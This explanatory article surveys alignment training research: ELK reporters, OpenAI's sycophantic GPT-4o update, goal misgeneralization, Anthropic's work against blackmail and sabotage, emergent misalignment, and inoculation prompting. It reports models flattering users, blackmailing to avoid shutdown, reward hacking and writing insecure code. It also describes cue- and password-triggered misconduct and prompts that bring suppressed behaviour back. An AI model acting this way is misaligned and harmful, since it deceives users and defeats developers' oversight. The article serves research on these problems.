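They would prefer to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. To predict a faked video correctly, it must in some sense have worked out that the camera will be showing a fake. Developers could train a "reporter", an extra part of the model, to answer questions about simple cases where people are sure of the truth. But at least two kinds of reporter would give the right answers in those cases:

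- A direct translator answers from what the model has worked out about the diamond.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video.

They disagree only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contain no such cases with correct answers. If people mislabelled a few training cases, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes.

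The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers adding sensors that people can check before they answer, but whose readings the model never has to predict in training. This might expose some tampering. But a human simulator could learn to predict those readings too, and give the answer a person would reach from all the sensors. Some kinds of tampering might not show up on any sensor.

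These arguments describe what could happen, and the follow-up explicitly makes no claim about how likely it is. A few more cameras might be a good solution against a weak system. The arguments become serious when the system is much better at fooling sensors than people are at designing sensors.

### The thumbs-up that made ChatGPT flatter people

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The company reported that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

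OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings were new labels, so they changed the training objective. OpenAI believes that the added signal and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple weighted average shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the original reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If w is the weight on users' ratings, the totals are

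honest: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w,

flattering: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w.

The honest answer scores highest as long as users' ratings make up less than a third of the total. Above that, training reinforces flattery, even though the original reward is still higher for honesty.

In its early assessment, OpenAI said the problem may have come from a combination of changes rather than from the ratings alone. These changes, which included better use of the model's memory of users and fresher data, had each looked beneficial. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users, too, judge with partial information, because they usually rate an answer before seeing how the advice turns out.

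The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its other behaviour tests also gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

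## Can better training examples change what a language model pursues?

OpenAI's update changed the reward. A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward if its training examples do not show which goal the developer meant. In that case, better examples can correct the goal itself rather than hide the flaw.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play it. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, and the coin was always at the right end of the level.

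The agent learned to play well, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies.

The researchers then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Even when only 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin much more often, and larger percentages increased this further.

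The original levels could not teach the difference between running to the end and fetching the coin, because both earned 10 points every time. The game automatically generated widely varied layouts, but the coin was always at the end. Suppose 2% of the coins are moved to random places, and an agent that always runs right hits half of those by accident. It earns an average of 9.9 points per level, while an agent that fetches the coin earns 10. The difference is small, but the agent that fetches the coin scores higher on every level where their scores differ.

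A small share is not always enough. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within an area around that corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earned a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, which destroyed monsters but earned no points. Agents trained on games of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Their training contained enough information to avoid this mistake, since apples had earned points and shields never had. But a strong preference for shields had still led to good scores. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters,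 behaved correctly.

Better examples also cannot fix a model's objective if the developer has not decided what that objective should be. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That choice was wrong only if the developer wanted the agent to pursue lines rather than yellow things, and the training examples were consistent with both goals.

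Language models can make the same kind of mistake. Shah and colleagues gave a model called Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown numbers, in which the computer asks for each number before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. It had learned to ask at least one question before answering.

### Refusals with and without reasons

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put AI models in fictional dilemmas. Models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its own models. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three tests that gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

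The researchers first generated many scenarios that, like the tests, gave the model an opportunity to misbehave. They kept about 10,000 responses in which it did not and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Every example showed the right action in a situation very similar to the tests, yet the misconduct rate fell only to 15%.

They then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to avoid deception. They deleted the instruction before training. The model still declined to misbehave in these examples, but it more often discussed its values and obligations. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

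In the conversations in a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the model. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model, which had no tools and nothing to gain, gave thoughtful advice. The table gives each dataset's size in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

| Training data | Size | Misconduct in the tests |
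|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, model declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, model declines and gives ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

CoinRun suggests one reason the explanations helped. Suppose the parcel company's AI agent finds a manager's private emails and could use them to stop the company from replacing it. A training example in which the agent carries on with its work fits several rules, such as "never mention private emails", "stick to the assigned task" and "do not threaten people to get your way". Following any of these rules leads to the right behavior here, but they lead to different behavior in other situations. An example that also explains why blackmail is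 wrong fits fewer rules.

The scenarios in these datasets are inputs and the responses are labels. The improvement from 15% to 3% therefore came from better labels, even though they recommended the same action as before. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their comparison does not completely isolate the reasons, because the extra instruction could also have changed the tone of the responses or how careful they were.

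Another experiment showed that the wording of the labels mattered a lot. To make the advice dataset, Claude drafted and revised a user's question, wrote an answer, and then rewrote the answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Skipping the question revision raised misconduct to only 2%, a change within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. The extra information that helped here went to the model writing the labels. Similarly, a judge of an AI's work may need to see more even when the AI does not.

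### Doing better only on the test

Training on test-like scenarios reduced misconduct in the three tests but not in Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many kinds of bad behaviour. The model trained on advice used far less data and had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour.

Anthropic had already trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never committed blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Like the parcel company's mock applications, the test-like scenarios improved the test results more than the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the remaining problem harder to detect.

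Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a similar problem in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, design training methods to raise smaller models' scores on safety benchmarks. In one experiment, the agents tried to protect a model against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. The agents could see scores on only one benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score on that benchmark. On two others, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so the model got worse on the second.

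### Documents, stories and tools that nobody uses

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude misbehaved mainly because nearly all of its safety training consisted of chats, while in the tests it used tools to act on its own. They suspect the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a different name.

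They therefore tried to change those expectations with documents instead of example conversations. Claude wrote articles about its constitution and stories about AIs that follow it, and the researchers trained a model on these before teaching it to chat. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not describe the test scenarios. These models started from an earlier stage of training, so the figures are not comparable with the 22% above. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour.

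An even simpler change was to add unneeded information to training conversations in which a user makes a harmful request. The researchers added descriptions of tools that were useless for the request, along with longer and more varied background instructions, and left the request itself unchanged. Performance on the misconduct tests still improved faster than before, by a small but significant amount. The extra text could help because it didn't change the right answer, so it gave the model examples of behaving well when tools were present, which its earlier safety training had lacked.

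The evidence on training models with documents about AI behavior is mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment with a model similar in size to o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither set. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code.

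On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic chats, the copies trained on stories of good and bad behaviour usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. On one chat benchmark, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour.

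Either of two differences between the companies' methods could explain the results. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, while Anthropic combined its documents with safety training. OpenAI's documents also described fictional choices, without fully explaining how the model itself should behave. More recently, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios at OpenAI improved behaviour well beyond the subjects covered in training.

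In each case a developer is reporting on its own models, and Anthropic also wrote the constitution, the training data and most of the tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers may get different results. They also do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its scoring if training rewarded it for doing so. *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026) supports that caution, reporting that training on such documents does not prevent the wider misbehaviour that can follow from learning these exploits.

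### How 164 examples outweighed a library

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model's goals can be shaped by midtraining, which here means training on documents after pre-training but before fine-tuning. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns trading crews to voyages. The AI could follow a Charter, which sets out who is qualified and whose turn it is, or choose the cheapest crew.

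Researchers midtrained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the Charter, and another on the same amount about clerks who maximise profit. Both models then learned to choose a crew, using 8,192 examples in which the Charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In new cases where the two rules led to different choices, each model usually followed the rule from its documents.

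The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite rule.

| Rule in the documents | Followed after neutral examples | Followed when 2% of examples opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximum profit | 92% | 46% |

The documents' apparent failure here and the success in CoinRun have much the same cause. In both experiments, nearly all the task examples were neutral between two goals, so the few that were not had great influence. Those few showed what the developer wanted in CoinRun but the opposite in this experiment. A developer who knew about the 164 examples could remove them, dilute them with good ones or add instructions to explain them away, but such examples could be hard to find in a large dataset.

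The change was also hard to notice in conversation, and an audit that asked the model about its principles would have missed it. The Charter model that had seen the conflicting examples could still describe the Charter and endorsed it about as often as before, but stopped following it, especially when that required a greater sacrifice.

Documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. Two of the Charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but never decided a case during fine-tuning. The documents raised compliance with those clauses from 19% to 53% in the larger of the two models tested, but only from 26% to 37% in the smaller one. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those clauses with general descriptions of the same length.

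The documents had much less effect when Baines and colleagues taught the neutral task with reinforcement learning instead of examples. Some models quoted the Charter while reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether these models had forgotten some of the rules or ignored them.

These experiments used a simple invented task, and the researchers ran most versions only once. They also note that leading companies may have better methods than the public ones. But ordinary training data quite likely contains conflicting examples, so the weakness is worth taking seriously.

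### Teaching the reason before the behaviour

Baines and colleagues also tried to reproduce an earlier method called model spec midtraining. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave. The method trains a model on material about the spec before fine-tuning it on examples of the behaviour. This is intended to make the model associate the examples with the reasons given in that material.

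In one test, some models first train on documents linking cream cheese to affordability, and others on documents linking it to America. All then train on the same examples of liking cream cheese. If the method works as intended, these examples should make the first group more favourable to affordability in general and the second group more favourable to America.

The documents could have this effect without any examples, so it is not enough to compare the finished models. Write T for the strength of an attitude, with M for midtraining and F for fine-tuning on the examples. The researchers calculated

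T(M and F) − T(F only) − T(M only) + T(neither).

Suppose favourable views of America score 50 with neither kind of training, 60 with the documents alone, 52 with the examples alone and 62 with both. The separate gains of 10 and 2 points add up to the combined gain of 12, so the interaction between them is zero. If the score with both were 70, the interaction would be 8 points, which would suggest that the documents had changed what the model learned from the examples.

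Across six models and two attitudes, one about affordability and one about America, the result was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and not significant in five. For each attitude, the model with the strongest effect showed no significant effect for the other, so it is hard to predict when the method will work.

Midtraining did better in a test closer to Anthropic's. When fine-tuning used only good examples, one model misbehaved in 6% of cases with midtraining and 44% without it. When 2% of the examples showed the opposite behaviour, the figures rose to 31% and 65%, so midtraining still roughly halved the misconduct. But at 20% bad examples, the midtrained model misbehaved in 67% of cases, as often as it had before any of this training. A second model did not return to its original rate until 80% of the examples were bad.

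### When the training method matters more than the data

All these approaches change a model's training data. Chen and colleagues also asked how much AI agents could achieve by changing the data alone. They tested this on sycophancy in a small model with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and ran the search four times, each under different restrictions. The score is again how much of the gap to perfect performance the best method closed, this time combined across several benchmarks.

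| What the agents could change | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Choice of public data, with ordinary fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Any data they could build, with ordinary fine-tuning | 4.5% |
| Any data they could build, plus one added term in the training formula | 18.7% |
| Data and training method | 26.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the "training objective", by which they mean the training method, including the formula that training minimises, matters more than the data. They wanted the same behaviour in all four searches, so the result does not show that the smaller model needed a different purpose.

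The added term compares the model's probabilities with those of a frozen copy of itself. Suppose a user insists that 7 × 8 is 54. The copy could receive the question without the user's opinion and assign 56 a probability of 95%. Training would then push the model towards the same probabilities even when the prompt includes that opinion. The unrestricted agents often also altered the copy's internal calculations to make it less sycophantic before using it as a teacher.

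This makes data harder to separate from method. The model is trained to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, so they work much like labels. A better teacher supplies better labels, as Claude's rewritten advice did.

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which also exaggerates the difference because a single low score pulls it down sharply. The best method that used only public data closed 41.0% of the gap on one benchmark and 1.5% on another, while the unrestricted method closed 67.7% and 33.3%. Across those two benchmarks, the unrestricted method did about 2.4 times as well on an ordinary average but about six times as well on a geometric mean.

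Chen and colleagues call the comparison a case study because it covers one behaviour in one small model and each search ran once. Another of their experiments is much more favourable to data. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and let it create training examples but not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that brought the model's alignment score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Although the early version had already received some alignment training and the audit covered only ten kinds of failure, good examples alone brought a capable model within seven points of the released version.

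### Training a model to agree with itself

Using the frozen copy is an example of consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers when someone rephrases a question, adds an opinion or asks for several attempts. This saves people from writing labels, because the model supplies its own, but the model can still give the same wrong answer every time.

Suppose a developer collects three answers to each question and keeps whichever kind is in the majority. This strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. If 20% of the model's answers are sycophantic, the majority will be sycophantic for only about 10% of questions. If 60% are sycophantic, the majority will be sycophantic for about 65%.

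In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven more-sophisticated methods on models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, in 63% of runs, and broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad examples in 72%. But they reduced sycophancy in only 25% of runs and usually made it worse.

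Africa and Mani suggest that the difference depends on how stable each behaviour is. A sycophantic model can praise and agree with the user in almost any situation, while a trick for cheating on one kind of task may not work on another. When they trained each model on its own most likely answers, without choosing among several, reward hacking still tended to fall but sycophancy hardly changed. Choosing among answers therefore seems to have helped entrench the sycophancy.

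This fits the success of the frozen copy in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A copy that answers honestly when it doesn't know the user's opinion can teach the model to answer honestly when the model does know it. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models often gave bad answers whether or not they knew the user's opinion, so their own answers were poor labels. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in ordinary Llama models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, but the average change was close to zero in versions that had.

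The training also affected behaviour it was not meant to change. On a separate test of harmful requests, where 0 means a model gives no harmful help, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs, including runs where the original fault became less common.

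## Does explaining bad examples away in training remove the behaviour?

Some of Africa and Mani's models had picked up broad misbehaviour from narrow bad examples. This is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant writes code with a security hole without mentioning it. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026) by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues. Researchers usually test for emergent misalignment by asking a model eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and having another model grade the answers.

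In a control experiment, Betley's team kept the insecure code but changed the users' messages so that they asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class about security. Models trained on this version showed no broad misconduct in the standard test. The team suggested that an assistant who secretly gives people unsafe code seems to have bad intentions, whereas a helpful assistant would write the same code for a teacher who asked for it.

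### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

A developer can use the same idea on bad examples that are too numerous or too useful to delete. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method at about the same time, in separate papers that are both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. It has four steps:

1. Take a fine-tuning dataset whose answers show something useful and something unwanted.
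2. Add an instruction to the examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leave the answers as they are.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

In one demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and capital letters. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the trained model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

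They then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. It prevented nearly all of the broad misconduct, but the models still wrote insecure code, as in the training examples, when asked for ordinary programs.

Wichers and colleagues tried to reduce the same behaviour that the examples showed. They trained a small model on solutions to programming problems, all of which cheated by returning the answer to the one test shown in the question. For instance, a function that should add any two numbers might always return 5 because the test was 2 + 3. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass only that test, the trained model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained without the request. With two of the four wordings of the request, it also solved more problems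 than it had before training. It could still learn to follow instructions and write valid code from solutions that cheated.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reinforcement learning in 2025. Their models had learned to exploit flaws in how coding tasks were scored, and became broadly misaligned as a result. Dubiński and colleagues report that telling the models during training that such exploits were acceptable reduced the broad misalignment by 75% to 90%. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used inoculation in some high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. The reward stays the same, so a model can still get reward by cheating. Africa and Holmes cite another study in which inoculation gave only partial protection against the cheating.

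### Why a request can prevent learning

Training changes a model most when the model assigns the training answer a low probability. Suppose a model writes insecure code 1% of the time when asked for a program, and 80% of the time when asked for an insecure one. If its only choice is between secure and insecure code, each insecure example pushes it towards insecure code in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already assigned to insecure code. This factor is 0.99 when the prompt doesn't ask for insecure code and 0.20 when it does.

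Researchers call this "explaining away" the behaviour. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe it for training on people's preferences. They treat the reward as a combination of separate rewards for different properties of an answer, such as being correct or being flattering. A prompt explains away an unwanted property if adding the prompt already makes answers with that property more likely, in the same way that training on the reward would. In symbols, the condition is

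log π₀(y | x, P) − log π₀(y | x) ≈ λ log c(x, y).

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x before this training, and P is the inoculation prompt. The score c(x, y) measures how strongly the answer shows the unwanted property, and λ sets the size of the effect.

Suppose the preference data favour flattery enough that training on them would quadruple the odds of a flattering answer over a plain one. If P alone quadruples those odds, training with P in place doesn't change them further. If P only doubles them, training doubles them again, and the model remains more flattering after the developer removes P. If P multiplies them by eight, training halves them, and the model should flatter people less than it did originally once P is removed.

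That last case is close to how a member of Wichers's team came to see the method. The team originally theorised that a model told to cheat would learn to follow instructions rather than to cheat in general. In a comment on the online post *Inoculation prompting*, the team member suggested instead that the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not strengthen a cheating personality.

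Several results fit this account. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five comparisons. The model in the fifth comparison had not learned to follow instructions and ignored the prompts. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt about writing code did not help unless it mentioned the flaws. But small changes in wording can also matter, and nobody has explained why. In a test on sycophancy, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

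The explanation also depends on what the model learns with P carrying over when P is removed. A flexible model could instead learn to behave one way on prompts like P and another way on everything else.

### Misconduct that depends on a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that this often happens, and not only with inoculation. They call it conditional misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training data. They first tested the simplest remedy, diluting bad examples with good ones.

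Suppose a fifth of the examples contain bad code and the rest are good chats. Training minimises the average of −log p, where p is now the probability the model gives to the kind of behaviour in each example. A model that misbehaved a fifth of the time everywhere would have an average loss of 0.50. One that misbehaved only when it saw code could bring the loss close to zero. The good chats therefore teach the model to tell the two situations apart, without teaching it to write secure code. (In CoinRun, a few moved coins worked well because they appeared in the same kind of level as the others.)

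The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on such a mixture and asked them the eight standard questions, which had nothing to do with programming. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to put the answer into a template as a piece of Python text.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, plain prompt | Misaligned answers, prompt with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chats | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
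| 20% insecure code, 80% good chats | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. The topic of a question can also be a cue. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

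Adding the good chats after the insecure code worked much better than mixing them in. About one answer in 240 (0.41%) was still misaligned, and the problem was substantial on only two of the eight questions. This is close to a repair for that cue, although an untouched model gave no misaligned answers. MacDiarmid's team found that larger-scale safety training removed the misconduct from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

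In the teaching experiment, the cue was a message about preparing class materials. It led GPT-4.1 to give misaligned answers even though it included a statement that the answer would contain no deliberate errors. Models trained on secure code showed almost no misconduct with the same message. GPT-4o trained on the teaching data gave only 0.3% misaligned answers. The legitimate reason had therefore changed what both models learned, but mentions of classes had come to trigger some of the broad misconduct in GPT-4.1.

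### When the opposite instruction brings it back

After inoculation, similar cues could still trigger the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tested it with other instructions. Telling the model it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back substantial misconduct, though the same words had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Depending on the instruction, up to 31% of the inoculated model's answers were misaligned.

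One experiment trained a model on 90 innocent-looking questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as one naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Only the 90 asked for answers in a particular format. Without inoculation, the trained model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format.

The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, the model seldom or never claimed to be Hitler when the test left this instruction out. When the test included it, the model claimed to be Hitler nearly every time, far more often than without inoculation. It also did so at a substantial rate when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect in some runs, but in others the rate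 reached 90%.

The model seems to have responded more to familiar words than to the instruction's meaning. This may be partly because the training data contained no examples of good behaviour under similar instructions, so nothing taught the model where the exception should end. With a different inoculation prompt, about imitating a well-known person from the twentieth century, however, the persona returned only when the test instruction was very close to the original. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a model's internal states can help predict which prompts will bring a behaviour back.

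These remedies often eliminated misconduct on ordinary prompts and generally reduced it on prompts with cues too. Dubiński and colleagues do not conclude that developers should abandon them, but they worry that a developer who tests only ordinary prompts will overestimate how safe the model is.

The researchers also tried to explain why inoculation had worked so well at Anthropic. Anthropic's models had trained on their own outputs, while the insecure code came from elsewhere. To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. After GPT-4.1 trained on another model's wrong answers, restoring the prompt made 21.6% of its answers to the standard questions misaligned. The figure was 11.6% after it trained on its own wrong answers, and similar or opposite prompts no longer caused any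 misconduct. Training on a model's own outputs also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

Anthropic's models had also written out their reasoning during training. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong answers written by a reasoning model reduced misconduct under the restored prompt from 18.4% to 6.3% even with the reasoning deleted, and to 3.1% with it included. In the reasoning, the model often explained that the user wanted a wrong answer, so the reasoning may have worked like a longer inoculation prompt.

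MacDiarmid's team also tried adding permission to cheat to finished attempts and then fine-tuning on them. This did not prevent broad misconduct, which fits the results with other people's code. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general permission to misbehave seems to be enough in reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning on fixed examples needs a prompt that describes the particular fault. A developer who does not know what is wrong with the examples would struggle to write such a prompt.

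### How much would any prompt do?

If a model learns to link its bad behaviour to a training prompt, removing the prompt may suppress the behaviour even if the prompt never asked for it. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) tested this by training models with irrelevant statements in their prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. In several of its seven setups, leaving out the irrelevant statement at test time suppressed some of what the model had learned. In a few cases, the irrelevant statement worked as well as an inoculation prompt.

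A fixed prompt can also suppress behaviour the developer wants to keep. When Riché and Warncke trained a model to answer in French while inoculating it against a playful tone, the fixed prompt suppressed much of both. They then used thousands of different wordings of the prompt, so that no single phrase marked the training data. This brought back most of the French and increased the playful tone only slightly. In most of their other setups, however, varying the wording also brought back much of the behaviour they were trying to prevent.

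Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found much less evidence that any prompt works. They trained a model on answers written in an evil persona and scored how evil its later answers were. Random sentences in the training prompts left 97% of the effect, and neutral instructions left 95%. Prompts that asked for evil answers reduced the score from 92 to about 32. These prompts also made the model assign a higher probability to the training answers, as the explaining-away account predicts. But most of the remaining effect disappeared when the test used a different system prompt, the text that gives a model its general instructions, so part of the protection did depend on the mismatch between training and testing.

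*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* gives further evidence that the prompt's meaning matters. Strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and did better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the test included the inoculation prompt. A simple link between that prompt and the bad behaviour cannot explain this.

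Riché and Warncke think that when inoculation works well, most of the effect comes from asking for the behaviour. The share that comes from having any fixed prompt, whatever it says, seems to vary a lot between setups. Researchers can estimate that share by testing irrelevant prompts for comparison, which early tests often didn't do.

### Teaching the model where the exception ends

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) proposes stratified inoculation, which adds the good examples that plain inoculation lacks. The developer takes a small set of examples that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one, and pairs them with many kinds of prompt, including ordinary instructions, unrelated text and instructions not to misbehave. All the other examples get the inoculation prompt.

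In the main tests, 5% of the examples were clean, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, models trained this way showed less unwanted behaviour than models trained with plain inoculation when the prompt did not ask for it. On average, they also kept more of the wanted behaviour. Repetition alone did not explain the gain, since repeating the same clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less.

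Putting bad answers among the clean examples substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, while putting good answers under the inoculation prompt did little harm. When a developer is unsure about an example, the safer choice is therefore to inoculate it.

A user could still bring the behaviour back by asking for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues made this less likely to work by replacing some of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with good ones. Replacing half roughly halved the behaviour under that prompt. They also trained models to misbehave only when the prompt included a password, which a company could delete from users' messages. Wrong passwords had much less effect than the right one, but Africa and Holmes later found that variants of a password could bring the behaviour back.

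Africa and Holmes replace the English inoculation prompt with a new token that users cannot type. Each token has its own list of numbers inside the model, and the researchers adjust only the new token's numbers until the model treats it as a name for the unwanted behaviour. They then use the token as the inoculation prompt, mix in clean examples as in stratified inoculation, and delete the token before release.

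After one model was trained with stratified inoculation on a task about dangerous sports advice, typing the English inoculation prompt made 32% of its answers to the standard questions misaligned. After training with the new token, the same prompt made only 0.1% misaligned. This improvement depended on giving the token a meaning. When the researchers skipped that step and started the token as a copy of the word "thing", typing "thing" brought the bad behaviour back in two of the three models.

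The protection was weaker against someone who had the model's weights and could search automatically for a harmful prompt. On one model, prompts found this way brought back nearly as much of the behaviour as they did after inoculation in English.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, taught models the meaning of a new token earlier in training, using documents about AIs that misbehave only in a special quarantine mode. In a model with 120 billion parameters, the rate of broad misconduct after training on bad examples fell from 41% to 17%. But ordinary inoculation did at least as well, the results did not replicate reliably in a smaller and a larger model, and prompts similar to those used in training still led to misconduct.

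A developer can also use removable weights in place of a prompt. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, first train a small add-on to produce the unwanted behaviour. They freeze it and attach it to the model while a second add-on learns from the mixed examples, then discard the first. This works even when the model cannot produce the behaviour on request. In one test, the training answers were in French and in a cipher that the model did not know. With the frozen add-on, the model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher, while ordinary inoculation did not stop it from learning the cipher.

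The simplest version of the add-on also left fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompts did. Versions that kept more of the wanted behaviour generally let through more of the unwanted behaviour too. Results varied so much between setups that the average advantage over older methods is uncertain.

### Is the behaviour still there?

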